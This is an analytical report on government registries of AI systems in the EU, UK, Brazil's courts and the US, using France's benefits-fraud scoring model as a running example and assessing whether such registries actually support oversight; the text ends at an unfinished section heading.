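# Government registries of AI models and whether they help oversight

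## What a government model registry is and what it is for

A government registry of AI models is a central, structured list of the AI models or systems that public bodies use. Since about 2020, governments, cities and court systems have built such lists, calling them registers, inventories, repositories or transparency records. Their stated purpose is mostly oversight. Regulators, auditors, courts and legislatures have a duty to check what government does with AI, and journalists and citizens have an interest in checking it, but none of them can examine a system they don't know about. Researchers disagree about whether the lists help these groups.

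France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), heads a network of local funds that pay benefits to 13.8 million households every month. The amounts depend largely on what households declare about their income, work and family, and staff check some files for errors. To help staff choose files, CNAF built a model that scores each one by the likelihood of a large overpayment, meaning at least €600 in total over at least six months. The scores led to 166,000 checks in 2024, according to CNAF's technical note *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). That was under 1 per cent of all checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons, but 46 per cent of the checks that staff made on site.

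Suppose an auditor reviews the file of a claimant whom a local fund checked in February 2026. The auditor wants to know which model produced the score on the day of the check, where else that model runs, whether it has changed, and who may inspect it.

Which model ran depends on the date. Until the end of 2025 the local funds used a model that CNAF had designed in 2018. In January 2026 CNAF replaced it with two models, because a reform had begun to fill in claimants' income declarations automatically, which reduced claimants' errors. One model covers the months before the reform and the other the months after it, and a file's score weights the two by how many of the last 24 months fall on each side. The reform reached five departments in October 2024 and the rest of the country in March 2025. If CNAF applies the weighting to each department's own date, the post-reform model supplied about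 two thirds of a score in Hérault at the start of February 2026, and a little under half of a score in Paris. The note also labels the new tool inconsistently, with 2025, the year it was built, in some places and 2026, the year it was deployed, in others.

Inspection has been a matter for the courts. The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net and other claimants are challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF had refused to disclose the code of the model in use, then published the new code on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says in a court filing that five days later the fund submitted a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current version's code and did not mention the publication. This is one party's account, but the dates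 show how easily "the current version" can become ambiguous.

Public auditors do examine government AI models. Australia's auditor-general examined the tax office's models in detail, including four for assessing work-related expense claims, according to iTnews' *ATO's AI models draw deep scrutiny*. Britain's National Audit Office is used to auditing traditional algorithms, whose basis is usually transparent, but its *How to audit artificial intelligence models* treats machine learning as different, partly because so much depends on the training data.

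The French case also illustrates the difference between four terms that people often confuse. The model is the trained component, here a logistic regression, which multiplies a short list of facts about a file by fixed weights and turns the sum into a probability. The system is the product built around the model, here the software that collects a claimant's data, blends the two scores and passes the result to staff. A use case is the purpose for which one body uses a model or system, such as choosing files to check. CNAF also plans to use the model in its work on preventing overpayments, which would be a second use case. A deployment is one model or system in use at one public body for one purpose, so each local fund that picks files by score counts as a separate deployment. A list with one line for the French tool could therefore include every system but leave out most deployments.

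### Two things called a registry

To a software engineer, a model registry is software that stores the model files themselves. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of machine-learning operations in healthcare, defines it as a central repository for trained models, their metadata and their versions. In MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, the first model a team registers under a name becomes version 1, and the next becomes version 2. Each version links to the training run that produced it, where an engineer can look up the data and settings. The team attaches a movable label, such as "champion", to the version meant for live use. The live system loads whichever version has the label, so the team can switch models, or switch back, by moving the label and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

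An auditor with access to this kind of technical registry could fetch the exact file, run the claimant's data through it and see whether the same score came out. But because the "champion" label can be moved, it does not show which version the system was loading on a given day in February unless the team also kept a dated log of the moves. Other evidence may be stored elsewhere. *An Analysis of MLOps Architectures* (2024), a review of published designs, distinguishes the store of models from the stores of training results and of packaged software ready to run. A technical registry also need not contain anything about the legal basis for the scoring or the caseworker's part in the decision. It covers only the models that somebody put into it, so it may have no record of a copy running in another agency.

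A documentary registry holds descriptions of models or systems, not the models themselves. Nearly all registries published by governments are of this type. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, found 83 of them worldwide, 75 in operation, and compared what they record. The most common fields are the system's name, a description of its task and the unit responsible for it. The ten most common also include the technique, the development status, the data sources, whether the system uses personal data, and a contact.

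A good entry gives an auditor the tool's purpose and the office to write to. A list covering the whole government is also the one place to look up where else a model runs, if every public body has filled in its part. But those ten fields don't include a version number or the date of the last change. If CNAF's tool had been in a registry with only these fields, its entry could have stayed almost unchanged when the fund replaced the 2018 model with its successors.

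One registry can combine both types. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena mention that Brazil's judiciary keeps a national repository of software projects, including AI systems, that stores versions of the files. Few government lists do this, and most auditors will work from a description.

### The vocabulary of oversight

A model's provenance is the record of its developer and supplier, any underlying model it was built on, and its training data. For the French tool, this includes the fact that CNAF fitted the new models to 12,000 randomly chosen files covering October 2021 to March 2023, whereas the old model was trained on data from 2015 to 2017.

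A version is an identified state of a model between two changes. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) explains that on public model-sharing platforms, every saved set of changes has its own entry in the model's history, and developers tag the states they consider stable. Some changes affect only the documentation, so a new entry does not always mean that the model behaves differently.

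Reuse means using a model in an organization or for a purpose other than the one its makers built and tested it for. It is one reason to keep a registry, since a second agency can find a model and save the cost of building its own. It is also risky, because the first agency's tests may show little about how well the model will work on the second agency's cases.

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that alters its performance. CNAF freezes its model for several years at a time. This prevents the results of past checks from feeding back into the scores, but the conditions the model describes keep changing. The 2018 model stayed in use through a 2019 reform of the in-work benefit and a 2021 reform of housing aid, and its training data reflected neither.

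An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm or a serious failure. The best-known European example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) recounts how the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Audit access is the right and the practical ability to examine the documents, logs, data, code and model behind a registry entry. An auditor may have the legal power to see the code but no staff who can run it. A published description doesn't by itself provide either the right or the ability.

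### From software practice to city websites

Technical registries grew out of software engineering, where teams had long kept every version of their code. *ModelHub* (2016), a research system, applied this practice to neural networks, with commands to save, compare, archive and publish models. Companies then took up the idea. *Introducing the MLflow Model Registry* (Mewald, Zaharia and Simeone, 2019) announced the MLflow tool and gave three reasons for it. A model may behave differently when it is retrained, the people who train a model are often not the people who put it into service, and a large company may be managing hundreds or thousands of models. The registry marked each version as in development, staging, production or archived, and let a manager control who could approve a move between stages. It served the organisation that owned the models, not outsiders.

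Public registries began a year later, also in Amsterdam. On 28 September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened an online register of the city's algorithms, probably the first of their kind. The Finnish company Saidot built both, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) lists chatbots and a library stock system in Helsinki's register, and a parking control programme, a sorter for residents' complaints and a tool for prioritising investigations in Amsterdam's. The registers were meant for independent auditors as well as citizens, according to openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the white paper behind them. The white paper called for entries on datasets, non-discrimination, human oversight and risks, and for a record that would follow an algorithm from its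 development to its dismantling.

The cities published much less than that. Cath and Jansen counted eight entries in 2021, five in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam, none of them on welfare or law enforcement. While they were finishing their article, Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's main page without a clear explanation. One was for a trial of gait recognition to enforce distancing in the pandemic. Eight entries from two early adopters in their first year are weak evidence about registries in general. The absence of welfare and law enforcement systems is harder to dismiss, because Dutch courts had recently struck down a welfare fraud system after the government had disclosed very little about how it worked.

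National schemes followed quickly. In December 2020 a US executive order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and the EU, the UK and Brazil's courts have each set up a registry or legislated for one. The Dutch national register grew from 347 systems in the 2024 count by Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena to over 1,300 in the latest figures. In November 2025 Canada published a trial version of its first government-wide register for consultation, with 409 systems. But a Colombian government dashboard went offline in May 2023 because nobody renewed the software licence.

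Few rich countries have registries. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 36 member states, 35 of which use AI somewhere in government. Six have an open register of algorithms: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the UK. Eleven, including those six, have a law or standard that requires public bodies to document their algorithms. Three countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to report their AI use cases to a central repository inside government, and ten more make reporting optional.

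These figures cover 2023 and 2024, before most of the EU's AI Act applied, and leave out Germany and the United States, which did not take part. The American absence matters because 37 of the 75 working registries that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found were American. The survey also lists Canada as having an open register a year before its government-wide one appeared, so the category must be loose. Even with a loose category, most of these governments use AI but have no public list of where they use it.

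### Help, no effect, or a substitute

This doesn't mean that the other countries should hurry to build a registry. A registry might help oversight by leading an auditor to a system, the office responsible for it and possibly the exact version, or it might make no difference. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) studied how Dutch organisations fill in their registers. They describe an entry as needing upkeep until the algorithm is retired, and found that organisations give this upkeep very different levels of attention. An entry that was once accurate but has not been updated since takes little work, but it doesn't help anyone.

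A registry might also replace the oversight it was meant to support. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two city registers as a way for people to monitor AI services and come to see AI as an ordinary public utility. Cath and Jansen replied that this was the danger, because a page of harmless chatbots makes government AI look benign while the contentious systems stay off the list. They call the result "ethics theater". In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about Canada's much larger register, asking whether such lists enable accountability or "merely institutionalize its appearance".

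These outcomes differ mainly in what someone like the French auditor can get with a claimant's file and a date. The entry may lead to the model that ran that day, or it may be all that the public body will hand over. The size of the list and the polish of the website don't show which will happen.

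## The registries of the EU, the UK, Brazil's courts and the US government

Each registry records something different. An entry in the EU's database will describe a product that a supplier offers, with separate entries for the public bodies that use it. An entry in the UK's repository describes an algorithmic tool, one on the Brazilian judiciary's platform describes a court's AI project, and one in a US inventory describes a purpose for which an agency uses AI. An auditor with the French claimant's file would therefore learn something different from each. The registries also differ in their legal basis. The EU's database rests on a regulation that binds 27 states, whereas a British government could drop the UK's scheme without asking Parliament.

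### The EU: an entry for the product and one for each public user

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024. Most of the Act's duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or medical devices. The rest serve purposes listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The Act's database is for the Annex III systems. Under Article 71, the Commission must set it up with the member states. Article 49 sets out who must register, and Annex VIII lists what they must enter.

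The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public body can be either, and one that builds a tool for its own use is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

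Under the EU AI Act, a provider must register itself and its Annex III system before it supplies the system or puts it into service. It enters its contact details, the system's trade name and any other identifying reference, the system's intended purpose, and a short description of the data the system uses and how it operates. It also lists the member states where the system is available and states whether the system is still on offer, withdrawn or recalled. Finally, it provides the instructions for use and a copy of its declaration that the system conforms to the Act.

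Among deployers, only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting for them have to register. Before using a system, they must link to the provider's entry, give their contact details, and summarise their assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, along with any data protection assessment they have done. An authority that finds no provider's entry may not use the system and must tell the supplier. A private bank that uses an Annex III system to score borrowers does not have to register, but the company that sold it the system does.

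Both duties would apply to CNAF's scoring model. CNAF would be the provider because it built the model and put it into service under its own name. The local funds that pick files by score would be deployers, and if they use the model under their own authority, each would have an entry linking to CNAF's. An auditor could then find out which funds use the model.

It is less certain that the French tool would have to be registered at all. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and CNAF could argue that a score which only selects files for checking does none of these things. The Act also applies only to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", according to the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of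 logistic regression, the technique behind the French model, from this definition.

A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is on the Annex III list, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act as adopted in 2024 still requires the provider to register the system and summarise its reasons. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement.

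Both providers and public deployers must keep their entries up to date, but the Act sets no interval for this. Annex VIII has no separate field for a version number or the date of the last change, though a provider could include a version number in the identifying reference. The closest the Act comes to specifying when an update is due is its requirement for a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that had planned from the start to retrain its model every year could therefore replace the model on schedule without ever making a substantial modification.

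Providers and authorities register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure, non-public section of the EU register, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Providers leave out the description of the data and the operating logic from these entries, and police forces or border agencies that use a system leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. Systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU's. The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so those appear in neither.

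The 2026 amendments may also have reduced the number of critical infrastructure systems that require registration. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only "safety components", meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Under the new wording, a part performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate such dangers. A recital in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that AI which serves only efficiency, automation or user assistance does not qualify. A program that times a water company's pumps to save electricity would probably no longer require registration, unless its failure could put people at risk.

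The amending law also postponed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than a month before the rules were due to apply. According to a recital, the rules were postponed because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. Until the rules apply, the law does not oblige anyone to register a high-risk system, so the EU has no figure to compare with those of the other three. Any early entries would be of little use for measuring coverage.

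The Act covers systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the French models of January 2026 count as high-risk and CNAF doesn't change their design significantly, they need not appear in the database until August 2030, and CNAF might have replaced them by then.

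### The UK: a record for each tool

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a government policy with no statutory basis. It consists of a template for describing a tool, guidance on filling in the template, a document on scope and exemptions, and a searchable repository of completed records. The standard was voluntary for public bodies when it began in 2021. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it is now mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The document that sets this scope dates from December 2024.

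The standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector. This distinction matters for benefits, the field of the French example. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, must file because it is a government department, but a local council that scores housing benefit claims can choose whether to file.

The standard covers algorithmic tools, a wider category than AI. A logistic regression with fixed weights is plainly an algorithm, so departments would not have to settle whether it counts as AI. But they must record a tool only if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. That includes a chatbot on a department's website and a score that steers caseworkers towards certain claimants, but not software that sorts a department's own invoices.

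Each British record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary in plain language for general readers, explaining what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and whom to contact. Tier 2, for specialists, covers who owns the tool and who supplied it, how the tool fits into the decision and what the staff involved do, the technical specification, the data, and the risks and the measures against them. The specification has fields for the name and version of each model, so an auditor could find these in a well-kept record. The EU's form has no dedicated field for this information.

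The government published version 4 of the template in May 2025. Because the standard is a policy, departments have no legal deadline for correcting a record when a tool changes, and they cannot be fined for failing to correct it. Each tool's owner also writes its record. Anyone can read the published records in full, whereas the EU's registry has a closed section for regulators. If a department relies on an exemption, the exempt information does not appear in the repository.

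The repository held 125 records in April 2026. In its January 2025 plan for digital services, the government promised to build on the standard to "increase openness about AI usage", as quoted by the Government Digital Service.

### Brazil's courts: from a store of models to a catalogue

Brazil's registry, Sinapses, is the only one of the four that began as a place to store the models themselves. The state court of Rondônia, in the Amazon, developed it. A cooperation agreement made it a national platform in 2018, and analysts from Rondônia kept improving it, according to the regional news site Rondônia no Ar. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), the council that oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, then made the platform part of its rules. In 2020 it issued Resolution 332, on ethics, transparency and governance in the courts' use of AI, and in December of that year an ordinance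 regulating AI across the judiciary.

The idea behind Sinapses was close to that of the technical registries software companies use. A court would build a model, keep it on the platform and let other courts use it, so that a model for sorting petitions in one state would not have to be built again in another. TRT4's *Introdução à Inteligência Artificial para o Poder Judiciário* (2026), a course outline from a regional labour court, still describes Sinapses as a market of models that each court can build, share or take from others.

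A draft revision of the rules, CNJ (2024), defines Sinapses as software to store, test, train, distribute and audit AI models. The final text, CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), keeps the same five functions. It repealed Resolution 332 and is the registry's legal basis today. The council made this rule for the courts it supervises, and it is not an act of Congress.

Resolution 615 nevertheless creates something more like a catalogue, because courts must register every AI solution they use or are developing. Through Sinapses, they tell the council when the research stage ends, when development starts and when the tool enters regular use. They also state what they want the tool to achieve. The resolution again encourages sharing by discouraging a court from developing its own tool when another court already has a compatible one for the same purpose.

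The other requirements depend on the level of risk, which the court itself assesses using criteria from the council's AI committee. High-risk tools include those that weigh evidence, interpret facts as crimes, or reach conclusions about how the law applies to a particular case. A court must register a high-risk tool before development begins, update the entry at each new phase or relevant version, and add a public summary of its impact assessment. For a low-risk tool, the court can wait until just before the tool goes into use, and the entry need only give the purpose, a description of the objectives, whether the court developed the tool alone or with others, and whether it bought or built the tool.

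Much of the AI that Brazilian courts now use is classed as low-risk. The resolution puts tools that draft text for judicial decisions in this category, provided that the judge supervises them and settles the final version. Drafting is also what courts most often want from AI. CNJ (2025), a survey of the courts' projects, found that 82 of 157 used generative AI, mainly to create legal content such as draft orders and judgments. A judge's drafting assistant may affect more litigants than a rare tool for weighing evidence, but its registry entry can be much less detailed.

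The resolution also lets courts withhold a tool's source code, data and other parts if a licence or intellectual property right prevents them from sharing these. They must instead name the systems, databases and language models the tool relies on, with the version and supplier of each. The council excuses courts from depositing very large databases as well. In these cases a Sinapses entry is a description, even if the platform is defined more broadly.

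A Brazilian court's electronic case system must also show, on its main screen, which AI models it is running, their versions, their registration codes in Sinapses and the date the court last updated the list. The court must revise the list at least every twelve months, and whenever a model or version changes significantly. A lawyer or inspector could therefore go from a case file to the registry without knowing in advance that a model existed. None of the other three schemes has an equivalent rule. However, the screen shows only the versions in use now, so someone asking about an earlier decision would need the court to have kept its older lists.

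CNJ has asked those who want access to the Sinapses platform to fill in a request form, according to its *Plataforma Sinapses / Inteligência Artificial*. For everyone else, it must publish a list of applications on its website, with a plain description of each one, its risk level and what that level means. CNJ must review this list every twelve months or after a significant change. It may delete a tool that a court has suspended or abandoned if it announces and explains the deletion. This helps readers see what the courts use today, but it can make it harder to look into an old decision.

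The supervising committee is made up of judges, council staff, lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and representatives of civil society, though only the judges and council staff can vote. In September 2025 it asked for a specific diagnosis of how courts used the Sinapses platform, according to CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025). The minutes of its November meeting, CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), record that take-up was low and that measures were needed.

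CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes recording the diagnosis of 5 December, counted 55 projects in Sinapses. The survey had found 157 projects, 92 of them in regular use, across 43 courts. Most projects were not in Sinapses, or their courts showed no intention of registering them. Courts had built most of their tools in-house, each for its own judges, and seldom shared them through the platform. Most courts had not yet checked whether they complied with Resolution 615, or were still adapting to it.

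The committee concluded that Sinapses had to be redesigned. It described the change as an evolution into a documentation platform for technical, operational and governance information about the courts' tools. "Sinapses 2.0" would collect information on the systems that courts develop themselves, the systems they buy or share, and how each court governs its use of AI. Courts would update it continuously, so the council would no longer need to survey them every year to learn what they were using. The project already had a technical team and a budget. The members were to decide on the proposal at a meeting on 12 December.

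According to the minutes, the reasons for the change were low engagement and poor coordination between courts. The same survey suggests a further reason, which the committee did not spell out. When courts reported how they licensed their AI, 53 per cent of the answers were purchased institutional licences, 20 per cent were free or paid personal accounts, and only 23 per cent were the courts' own solutions. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models were prominent. A court that subscribes to such a model never holds the model file, so it has nothing to put into a store. Sinapses dates from a time when a court that wanted AI had to train a model, and its distinctive feature is of no use for a model used by subscription.

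This makes the redesign look less like a retreat, because a catalogue that covers rented models is more useful to an auditor than an almost empty store that excludes them. The change could still weaken oversight in courts that build their own models, since nobody can rerun a model from a description. It is unclear from the minutes whether courts will still be able to deposit files in the new version, which is expected to replace the old one gradually.

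Resolution 615 gave courts until March 2026, twelve months after its publication, to bring existing projects into line. The council scheduled the launch of the new platform, Sinapses 2.0, for a forum in Brasília on 24 April 2026, according to CNJ's *IAJus 2026*. Courts that registered their older tools by the deadline therefore did so on a platform that the council was about to replace.

CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), adopted the day before the forum, sets internal rules for the committee. The committee may set standards and filing deadlines for Sinapses, and it may order audits. Its monitoring is not disciplinary, so if a court ignores the registry, the committee can report the matter to the competent body but cannot punish the court. Sinapses 2.0 inherits this arrangement. Its form may be better, but courts that did not register before face no new penalty.

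### The United States: a yearly list of purposes

The executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to update their lists of AI uses every year, share them with one another and publish them. Congress put the duty into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act requires agencies to keep an inventory of current and planned uses, and to make it available to other agencies and, as far as practicable, to the public. The requirement lasts five years, so unless Congress renews it, it will lapse around the beginning of 2028, within months of when the EU's requirement begins.

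The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, issues the detailed instructions. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to compile their inventories at least once a year, submit them to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses.

Each entry describes a use case, including its name and purpose, the office responsible, the stage it has reached and whether a supplier was involved. Agencies must decide whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses, they also answer questions about safeguards such as testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals.

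The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases, of which agencies labelled 445, or about one in eight, as high-impact. Agencies report common commercial tools, such as the AI features in office software, in a separate category. This keeps routine software from dominating the list, but the total depends partly on how each agency distinguishes common tools from its own uses.

American inventories count purposes, which makes individual models harder to track. CNAF's scoring tool would take up two lines in such an inventory once the fund also used it to prevent overpayments, and the local funds would not be listed separately. An agency that used one purchased language model to summarise complaints, translate letters and answer staff questions might list it three times. Readers could tell that the entries referred to the same model only if the agency named it in each one and spelled the name the same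 way.

The statute requires agencies to maintain their inventories, but in practice they compile them in annual rounds. An entry describes the use at the time of the round, so a tool that an agency adopts after one round and drops before the next may never appear in a published list. Yearly files do have one advantage over a web page that officials overwrite. Anyone who keeps them can compare one year's entry with the next and see that something has changed, though not on which day.

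### The four compared

The registries can't be meaningfully ranked by size, because the UK's 125 records, the 55 projects in Sinapses at the end of 2025 and the 3,611 American use cases count different things under rules that apply to different bodies. A single British record may cover a tool that hundreds of offices use. The American total includes plans and pilots, and many uses that wouldn't need a record under the British rule because they don't involve the public.

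The four registries have different rules on updating entries. Only Brazil's ties updates to new versions of a tool, and only for high-risk tools. The EU imposes a general, continuous duty to keep entries up to date, the US requires updates at set intervals, and in the UK updating depends on the department that owns the record. All four rely on the public body or its supplier to notice when an entry is out of date.

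| Registry | What one entry describes | Who must file, and when | When the entry must change | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database (AI Act) | An Annex III system, plus a linked entry for each public body that uses it | Providers before supply, and public authorities before use, from 2 December 2027. For older systems intended for public authorities, by 2 August 2030 | Filers must keep it up to date, with no fixed interval | Most entries. Policing and migration systems are in a closed section, and critical infrastructure is in national registers |
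| UK repository (ATRS) | An algorithmic tool that influences public decisions or deals with the public | Government departments and public-facing arm's-length bodies, as a matter of policy | No statutory interval; the owner revises its own record | Both tiers of each published record, apart from exempt information |
| Sinapses (Brazil's courts) | A court's AI solution, in development or in use | All courts under Resolution 615: before development for high-risk tools, before use for low-risk ones | At each new phase or relevant version for high-risk tools; the public list at least every 12 months | A list with descriptions and risk levels, and summaries of impact assessments for high-risk tools |
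| US federal inventories | A use case, meaning one purpose in one agency | Federal agencies, except for individual uses in defence and intelligence, at least once a year | At each annual round | Each agency's public inventory, with common commercial tools in a separate category |

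## The case that central registries strengthen oversight

Defenders of registries inside and outside government give different reasons for supporting them. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), cites trust and efficiency. Its blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) calls open communication about algorithmic tools key to maintaining public trust and to sharing innovation between public bodies. The standard's official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, also cites public scrutiny and a "democratic right to information".

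Civil-society groups start from the public's right to information. In *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, written for a UNESCO-supported network of such groups, Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini argue that states already owe the public this information under human rights commitments, and that without it people may be unable to challenge a decision effectively. If they are right, a government should publish a registry even if few people read it. That would not show that registries improve oversight. The practical argument for registries rests on several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

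### From an unknown system to one that somebody answers for

People can't question a system they don't know exists. In 2021 GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, worked with the country's Transparency Council to send information requests to public bodies. They collected data on 90 automated decision systems, only 11 of which had any publicly available information (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024). One of the people who run GobLab's public list of algorithms told Arriagada and Garrido that citizens who learn of a system can request more information under the transparency law or file a complaint about a particular decision.

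This claim holds only if public bodies list systems that outsiders would not otherwise have found, rather than contentious ones that journalists and claimants have already learned about from leaks and lawsuits. The scandals that supporters cite don't settle whether registries would do this. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that opacity made several of them worse, including Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which generated false debts, and the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020. But British pupils knew that an algorithm was estimating their grades, so a one-line listing would have told them nothing new. A detailed record, published before the results, might have exposed the advantage the algorithm gave to private schools.

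A common form should also make systems comparable. The Estonian government has translated and piloted the British standard, so in principle a reader could compare British and Estonian records. This works only if officials understand each question in the same way and answer it. *Canada's proposed AI Register*, a commentary by the Canadian law professor Scassa, therefore recommends fillable forms with carefully defined terms.

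Nayyar and colleagues compared 27 transparency initiatives and found that most of them consistently gave a system's name and the agency using it. The initiatives were less consistent about suppliers and contracts, and they rarely disclosed effects or human oversight. Information on demographic bias and on how to complain was largely absent. The network responded with its own template of 50 questions, 32 of them marked as core. The questions cover whether the government has the right to audit the supplier, how people report harmful incidents, and what information remains unavailable. Readers can't compare systems on these points until governments adopt and answer such questions.

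One argument for registries is that a department has to find out what tools it runs before it can file. According to Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), the British standard, the ATRS, works by compelling departments to explain the role and context of each tool. Departments also send the ATRS team a quarterly report mapping their tools. A member of the team told Arriagada and Garrido that drafting a record usually takes a few weeks, possibly months, because staff have to get the information from many colleagues. This suggests that nobody had it all in one place beforehand.

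The mandate did produce records. The government had published 59 by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous twelve months. By the end of that year, according to the Government Digital Service, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. This covers only the tools departments had identified, so the claim depends on officials looking for them. It would be undermined if an audit or a leak revealed an important tool in a department that had reported a full list. How complete the lists are is a separate question with its own evidence.

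Supporters also expect that filling in the form will improve the tools. Knowledge Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a leaflet for local councils, says the standard will help them ask the right ethical questions when they build or buy a tool. People who run or contribute to registries told Arriagada and Garrido that developers often discover shortcomings, such as bias, when asked about a system's purpose and how it was built. That is plausible, but these people have a stake in the registries. Counting the tools that public bodies changed or dropped while filling in the form would be a stronger test.

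Once an entry names a system's owner, overseers know whom to hold to account. Scassa proposes linking each entry to the system's impact assessments and audits, and making it easy to find out whether the system has reduced a backlog or generated complaints. This would make it harder for owners to evade their responsibilities, because an overseer could ask the responsible office specific questions. But naming an owner works only if somebody can demand an answer and the owner faces consequences for refusing.

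In February 2026 a member asked in Parliament whether the British technology department maintained, or planned, a register of AI systems across government. The minister pointed to the ATRS in a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Ten days later another minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the ATRS the "primary mechanism" for telling the public how AI systems use data. Legislators now have a standard place to look, but when ministers answer by referring them to it, the answer is only as good as the records there.

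Finally, officials can use a registry to find work done elsewhere. Scassa names federal staff and the wider public as the two audiences for Canada's register, and says staff could use it to avoid duplicating effort and to collaborate across departments. In a small example from Chile, a woman from the hospital in Melipilla contacted the GobLab team and met the university group that had helped another hospital build a system. For this to happen regularly, officials have to search the registry before they buy or build, and a log of searches and purchases could show whether they do.

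The connection with oversight is weaker here. A finance ministry that sees three agencies paying for the same tool can ask why, and an official who finds an earlier user can ask what went wrong, but neither needs the list to be public. Ontario's ministries report their AI uses to a central ministry every year, but the province requires public disclosure only when a system deals directly with the public or makes a decision about someone.

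### Who uses the lists

Arriagada and Garrido studied whether registries create value, and for whom. They examined GobLab's list of 101 Chilean tools, the UK's repository, which then had nine records, and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European Commission collection of 1,666 cases. Only the UK's is a registry that public bodies must fill in. The Commission's collection is not the AI Act's database, and a university compiles the Chilean list, largely from press reports and other public sources. Both researchers work at that university.

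They examined each website for a month and interviewed people for about an hour each. They report nine interviews in the main text but list ten in the annex: four people who ran the registries, four who supplied information to them, and two university researchers who used them. They interviewed no journalists, auditors or lawyers.

Interviewees said that officials used the registries to look for ideas, teachers to find classroom examples, and researchers to choose cases to study. One researcher used the Chilean list to select systems in which a person has to make a particular decision. An academic who relied on the European list found during fieldwork that Italy's anti-corruption authority had never put one of the listed projects into use. That entry did lead to an inquiry, though the inquiry exposed an error in the list. Journalists had reportedly used the Chilean list to investigate automated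 decisions, but Arriagada and Garrido name no article, audit or lawsuit that resulted.

None of the three teams measured its registry's effects. The Chilean team checked visitor numbers about every six months, and the British team had no access to user statistics. The Commission's team said that algorithmic transparency was not a purpose of its collection. After their worldwide count, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena had also concluded that nobody had sufficiently explored the effects of registries, and that very few registries disclosed enough for anyone to evaluate a system. There is fair evidence that registries help researchers and officials find cases, but very little evidence that anyone with the power to correct a public body has acted on what they found.

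The closest example of an official response comes from Chile. When the Transparency Council learned that public bodies were using 90 systems with little public information about them, it began drafting guidance, and in August 2024 it published recommendations on what those bodies should disclose. GobLab's list helped the Council make its case, but the Council got its figures from information requests, and compliance with the recommendations is voluntary.

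### The face-recognition app in the American inventory

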